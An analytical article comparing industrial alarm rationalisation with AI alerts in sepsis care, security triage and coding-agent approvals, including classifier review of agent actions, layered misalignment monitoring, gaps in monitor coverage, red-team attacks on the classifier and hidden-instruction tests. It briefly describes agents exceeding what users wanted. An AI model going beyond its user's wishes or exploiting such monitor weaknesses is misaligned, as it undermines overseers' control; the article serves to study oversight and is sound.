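Nothing in the IEC 62682 definition of an alarm depends on whether a setpoint or a neural network triggered it. A rationalisation team could therefore put a predicted fault through the same review as any other alarm, and ask what response it calls for, how much time is left and how the operator can check it:

| Message from the AI | Response | Time left | How to check it | Where it belongs |
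|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's anomaly score is high | None defined | Unknown | Look through the contributing readings | An alert on a separate screen |
| Pump bearings are wearing out | Arrange a repair | Weeks | Inspect the pump | A maintenance request |
| The reactor vent is probably restricted and pressure is rising | Reduce the heating | About 20 minutes | Compare the vent flow with the valve position, and read a second pressure gauge | Possibly the alarm list |

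The time left before a variable reaches its limit is often the least certain part of a prediction. *OperAItor* estimates it by dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. If the pressure is 3 bar and rising by 0.05 bar a minute towards a limit of 4 bar, the estimate is 20 minutes. But if the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07 bar a minute, the time left could be 14 to 33 minutes, and an engineer should plan the response around 14. The rate may also increase as the fault develops. The paper describes its estimate as an indicator, not a validated prediction of when the plant will trip.

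An earlier warning is useful only if the operator can use the extra time. In the experiment with chemical engineering students, warnings before the alarm made diagnoses slightly faster but no more accurate. If an AI warns of high pressure 20 minutes ahead and the ordinary alarm still allows 15 minutes for a response that takes five, the warning mainly adds another message. The warning would be much more valuable where the ordinary alarm leaves too little time to respond.

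Any check on an AI prediction should use different sensors from the prediction itself, because a faulty gauge that misled the AI will seem to confirm the mistake. A company also should not count an AI prediction and an ordinary alarm as two layers of protection if they rely on the same sensor or operator.

The plant also has to repeat the review when the model changes. Retraining a detector may change which faults it finds and how often it is wrong, even if its messages look the same. Blakely notes that a detector moved to another process needs retraining and requalification, and that regulatory qualification is a burden in safety-critical settings. A plant could treat each new version like a setpoint change and replay past upsets through it before operators see its output.

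At Toledo, a detector trained on normal operation would probably have been flagging the plant since the morning, so another flag at 6:10 p.m. would not have helped. A useful message would have identified the gas plant as the source of the liquid in the mix drum, warned that naphtha could reach the furnaces in about ten minutes, and recommended closing the valve to the gas plant. The operators could have checked the message against the high flow from the gas plant.

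## People reviewing AI-generated alerts outside process plants

People in hospitals, computer security teams and software development also review alerts from AI while doing other work. Evidence from these settings matches much of what researchers found in plants, especially the harm from too many false alerts. But a plant engineer can often work out what a fault looks like and how long the operator has to respond, which is much harder in the other settings.

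### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment improves the patient's chances. Many hospitals use software that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other records, and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model and analysed the results in two ways:

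| Unit counted | AUC | Share of alerts that were real | False alerts per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | About 6 |
| Individual prediction | 0.62 | About 4% | About 24 |

The AUC is the probability that the model scores a case with sepsis higher than a case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The per-stay figures look better because they count each patient once, however often the software recalculates the risk. Staff receive alerts one at a time, so the per-prediction figures are closer to what they experience, unless the hospital suppresses repeat alerts for the same patient. The paper concludes that 24 false alerts for each true one would probably be unsustainable in routine care.

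A 2021 evaluation of the model's first version covered 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, 12% of its alerts were real, and its AUC was 0.63. The new version is much better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but the share of real alerts per stay is only slightly higher. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different patients. Still, the pattern is consistent with rare plant faults, where even an accurate detector can have a low positive predictive value (PPV).

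*Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* reports a positive predictive value of up to 21% for an intensive care model and calls this "worthless". That is too harsh if the response is a quick examination. At 21%, responding is worthwhile when missing a case is at least about four times as bad as responding needlessly, and a missed case of sepsis is easily that much worse than an unneeded quick examination. The paper's more serious concern is that intensive care staff already receive many alarms, and predictions with no clearly defined action add to them.

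The number of alerts can be manageable. Duke University Hospital tested a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department for six months. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. Even if no patient was in both groups, that is less than one patient an hour, compared with one alarm every ten minutes for a plant operator in normal running. Researchers later tested the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system.

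### Did the sepsis alerts help patients?

An earlier study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals using an alert system called TREWS. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between patients. But the study did not randomize response times. Clinicians may respond faster on quieter shifts or when the diagnosis is obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway.

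More recently, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared outcomes in 14,254 hospital encounters after staff could see a model's output with outcomes predicted for the same patients using earlier records. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%, or about 87 fewer deaths. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.5% compared with 47.0%. This is encouraging because it measures patient outcomes, not only the model's predictive performance. But a one-third fall in deaths among all patients is a lot to attribute to one alert, and other changes in care could have contributed.

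Filtering may make alerts more acceptable to staff. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) describes adding a language model to COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis four to six hours before symptoms become clear. Clinicians accepted the tool more readily, with no delay in antibiotics. Acceptance, like an operator's response rate, should rise when a filter removes false alerts, but a hospital also needs to know how many real cases the filter removed.

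*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, found that studies deal inconsistently with basic questions such as who receives an alert, what threshold triggers it, and whether staff can manage the total number of alerts. A plant's rationalisation team would have to settle these questions before putting an alarm into service.

### Security alerts

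Security analysts review alerts about possible intrusions, such as a login from an unusual country or a program copying thousands of files. In the 2023 controlled experiment on intrusion alerts, 50% of the alerts were false for one group of participants and 86% were false for another. The group with more false alerts took about 40% longer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

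Their precision, the share of alerts they labelled as attacks that were attacks, was 47% lower. The mix of alerts could explain this drop even if their judgement was no worse. Suppose an analyst recognises 80% of real attacks and mistakes 20% of false alerts for attacks. If 50 of 100 alerts are real, the analyst labels 40 real and 10 false alerts as attacks, so precision is 80%. If 14 are real, the same analyst's precision is 39%, about half as high. The extra time is therefore clearer evidence that false alerts did harm.

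AI triage is meant to save that time. The software gathers information about each alert, closes those that seem harmless and passes the rest to an analyst. Suppose that a team receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and that the software closes 95% of the false alerts and 10% of the real ones. At five minutes per alert, the result would be:

| | Alerts a day | Real attacks | Share real | Analysts' time |
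|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before triage | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 83 hours |
| Passed to analysts | About 59 | 9 | 15% | 5 hours |
| Closed by software | About 941 | 1 | 0.1% | None |

These numbers are invented, but they show why triage is attractive. Without triage, the team would need more than ten people working full shifts just to look at every alert. If the team has only two people, most alerts will go unread, and it will probably miss far more than one attack a day.

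### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

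Because most commands are harmless, a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argues that approval prompts no longer work as a meaningful safety control, but the approval rate alone cannot show whether that is true. Giving people a dangerous command and checking whether they notice would reveal more.

Anthropic had an outside company test whether 1,053 paid testers would reject a dangerous permission prompt. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

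This resembles the cry-wolf effect. The testers may have been less careful because they had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, but the decline within a session is harder to explain this way, since the stakes were equally low at the start. The agent waits for an answer, so the testers had plenty of time, and their failures show that giving reviewers time is not enough.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to relate to the user's goal, but users may also reject one because they prefer another approach. The higher rejection rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

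Many users reduced the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Plant operators do something similar when they suppress a nuisance alarm by hand and never restore it. Prompts may offer little protection if they lead people to turn off the checks altogether.

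### The case for letting software review first

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and in August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

Auto mode allows low-risk actions, such as reading files, without review. A quick filter checks the rest and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons about the action before making a final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

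| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The additional reasoning cuts false blocks from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 actions, but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. An engineer makes the same trade-off when moving a noisy alarm's setpoint further from normal operation. The test included only 52 dangerous cases, so the true miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

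In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while they rejected only six that it allowed. The 89% is slightly better than the 83% implied by the earlier test, perhaps because the commands were more obviously dangerous or because Anthropic had since improved the classifier.

The testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers rejected six of those, or about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a company should not multiply the two failure rates as if the checks were independent.

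Data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and another AI model graded the harm. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, so an independent repeat of the controlled study would be valuable.

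The results strongly support using the classifier instead of asking people to approve hundreds of routine commands, but they don't show that it is better than a careful expert who reviews a few important ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on.

### Missed alarms that nobody sees

The main objection to automated triage is that it can hide real alerts by closing them by mistake. An alarm that an operator ignores stays in the list, but an alert that the software closes doesn't appear on the analyst's screen. The share of real alerts among those the analyst sees may still improve.

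In the security example, the software wrongly closes one real attack a day among about 941 alerts. An analyst who checks a random sample of 50 closed alerts each day would find such a mistake about once every 19 days, even if they recognised every attack in the sample. By then, the software would have closed about 19 real attacks. Sampling can estimate how often the software misses attacks, but it is a poor way to stop any particular attack.

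A company can learn faster by testing the software on cases where it already knows the answer. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. OpenAI's monitoring has four automated layers before human response. The lowest layer uses activation probes, which check a model's internal calculations for signs of trouble. The next three are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

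Several layers can greatly reduce the number of alerts that people have to review, but each is another place to lose a real one. If every layer can dismiss an alert and passes on 95% of real problems, then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

Nearly one problem in five would never reach a person. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a laboratory needs to measure the whole system as well as each layer.

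A monitor also cannot flag activity it does not cover. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 and found that when the tests began, it did not cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A lack of alerts from those training runs was therefore no evidence that they were safe. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

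Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long an agent can keep attempting actions that the classifier rejects. But the user may have been away for hours and then have to make a difficult decision about work they did not follow, much like the Toledo night shift taking over in the middle of an upset. A short account of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier blocked it would help the user more than another approve button.

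### How these jobs compare with a control room

Five conditions make it easier for plant operators to respond well to an alarm, although many plants do not meet all of them. The other settings differ most in how much time people have and whether they find out if an alert was right:

| Condition | Well-run plant | Sepsis alerts | Security alerts | Agent permission prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined response | Recorded for each alarm | Varies: examine, test or treat | Investigate, then contain or dismiss | Approve or reject, often with little guidance |
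| Known time available | Estimated from the process | Hours, but uncertain for each patient | Depends on the attacker | Agent waits for an answer |
| Cap on alerts per person | Published targets | Depends on the threshold and staffing | Depends on detection rules and staffing | Usually none |
| Independent check | Another instrument or a colleague outside | Examination and laboratory tests | Other logs or the account's owner | Inspect the command and affected files |
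| Feedback | Process recovers or gets worse | Later diagnosis, but treatment can obscure it | Sometimes months later or never | Often none unless damage appears |

A plant operator who closes the right valve can usually watch the level stop rising, but a doctor who gives antibiotics after an alert may never learn whether the patient would have developed sepsis without them. If the patient stays well, the alert could have been false or the treatment could have worked. Staff therefore have difficulty learning from experience how far to trust the software.

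For an agent's user, the lack of a defined way to judge an action may matter more. "Approve or reject" gives the user a choice of responses but no guidance on what to check. A prompt could state what the command would change, whether anyone could undo it, and which part of the user's request calls for it, much like the record that a rationalisation team writes for an alarm. The link to the request is particularly important because, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

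Some AI monitoring also gives reviewers less time than a permission prompt does. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions without making the agent wait. The monitor can stop a conversation, but it may flag an action after the agent has already taken it. OpenAI cautions that a flag means only that the actions need review, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

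### Where the comparison with plants fails

Harmful actions by an AI agent may be much rarer than faults in a plant. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. About 17% of its blocks would be correct. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about 2% of its blocks would be correct. A person reviewing those blocks would see about 50 harmless actions for each dangerous one, and might soon start to ignore the blocks.

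Engineers also know a great deal about how a plant can fail. They know, for example, that if a pump stops, the flow through it should fall. A new kind of failure in an AI agent may have no equivalent signature. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

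Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, looks for misalignments by examining how users respond to a model. This provides some of the feedback that agent reviewers otherwise lack, since a user may complain about something no monitor was designed to find. But it works only after a failure has occurred and a user has noticed it, so a plant could not rely on it to prevent a petrol tank from overflowing.

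The greatest difference is that an attacker can adapt to an improved alarm, which a sticking valve cannot do. Past performance is therefore a less reliable guide. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with simulated harmful actions and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across shared and unseen attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so a security team should retest old attacks after every change.

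A perfect score can be misleading for the same reason. In another test, outside evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the evaluators had developed those scenarios against an older model. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the result is consistent with up to about 4% of similar scenarios succeeding. An attacker who studied auto mode itself might succeed more often.

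### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
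- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The obligation does not cover every system in these three settings. Sepsis software can be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment under EU law. A general programming agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands. According to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

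Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Hospitals using medical-device software would generally fall under the later date.

The article addresses several conditions that help plant operators, especially the ability to understand and override a system. But it sets no limit on alerts per person and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. A provider could produce much better evidence by inserting known errors during realistic work and measuring how many people notice, as the study of Claude Code did.

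Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only if both people are paying attention. If each reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, as the Claude Code testers did, and their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers would together catch about 25%.
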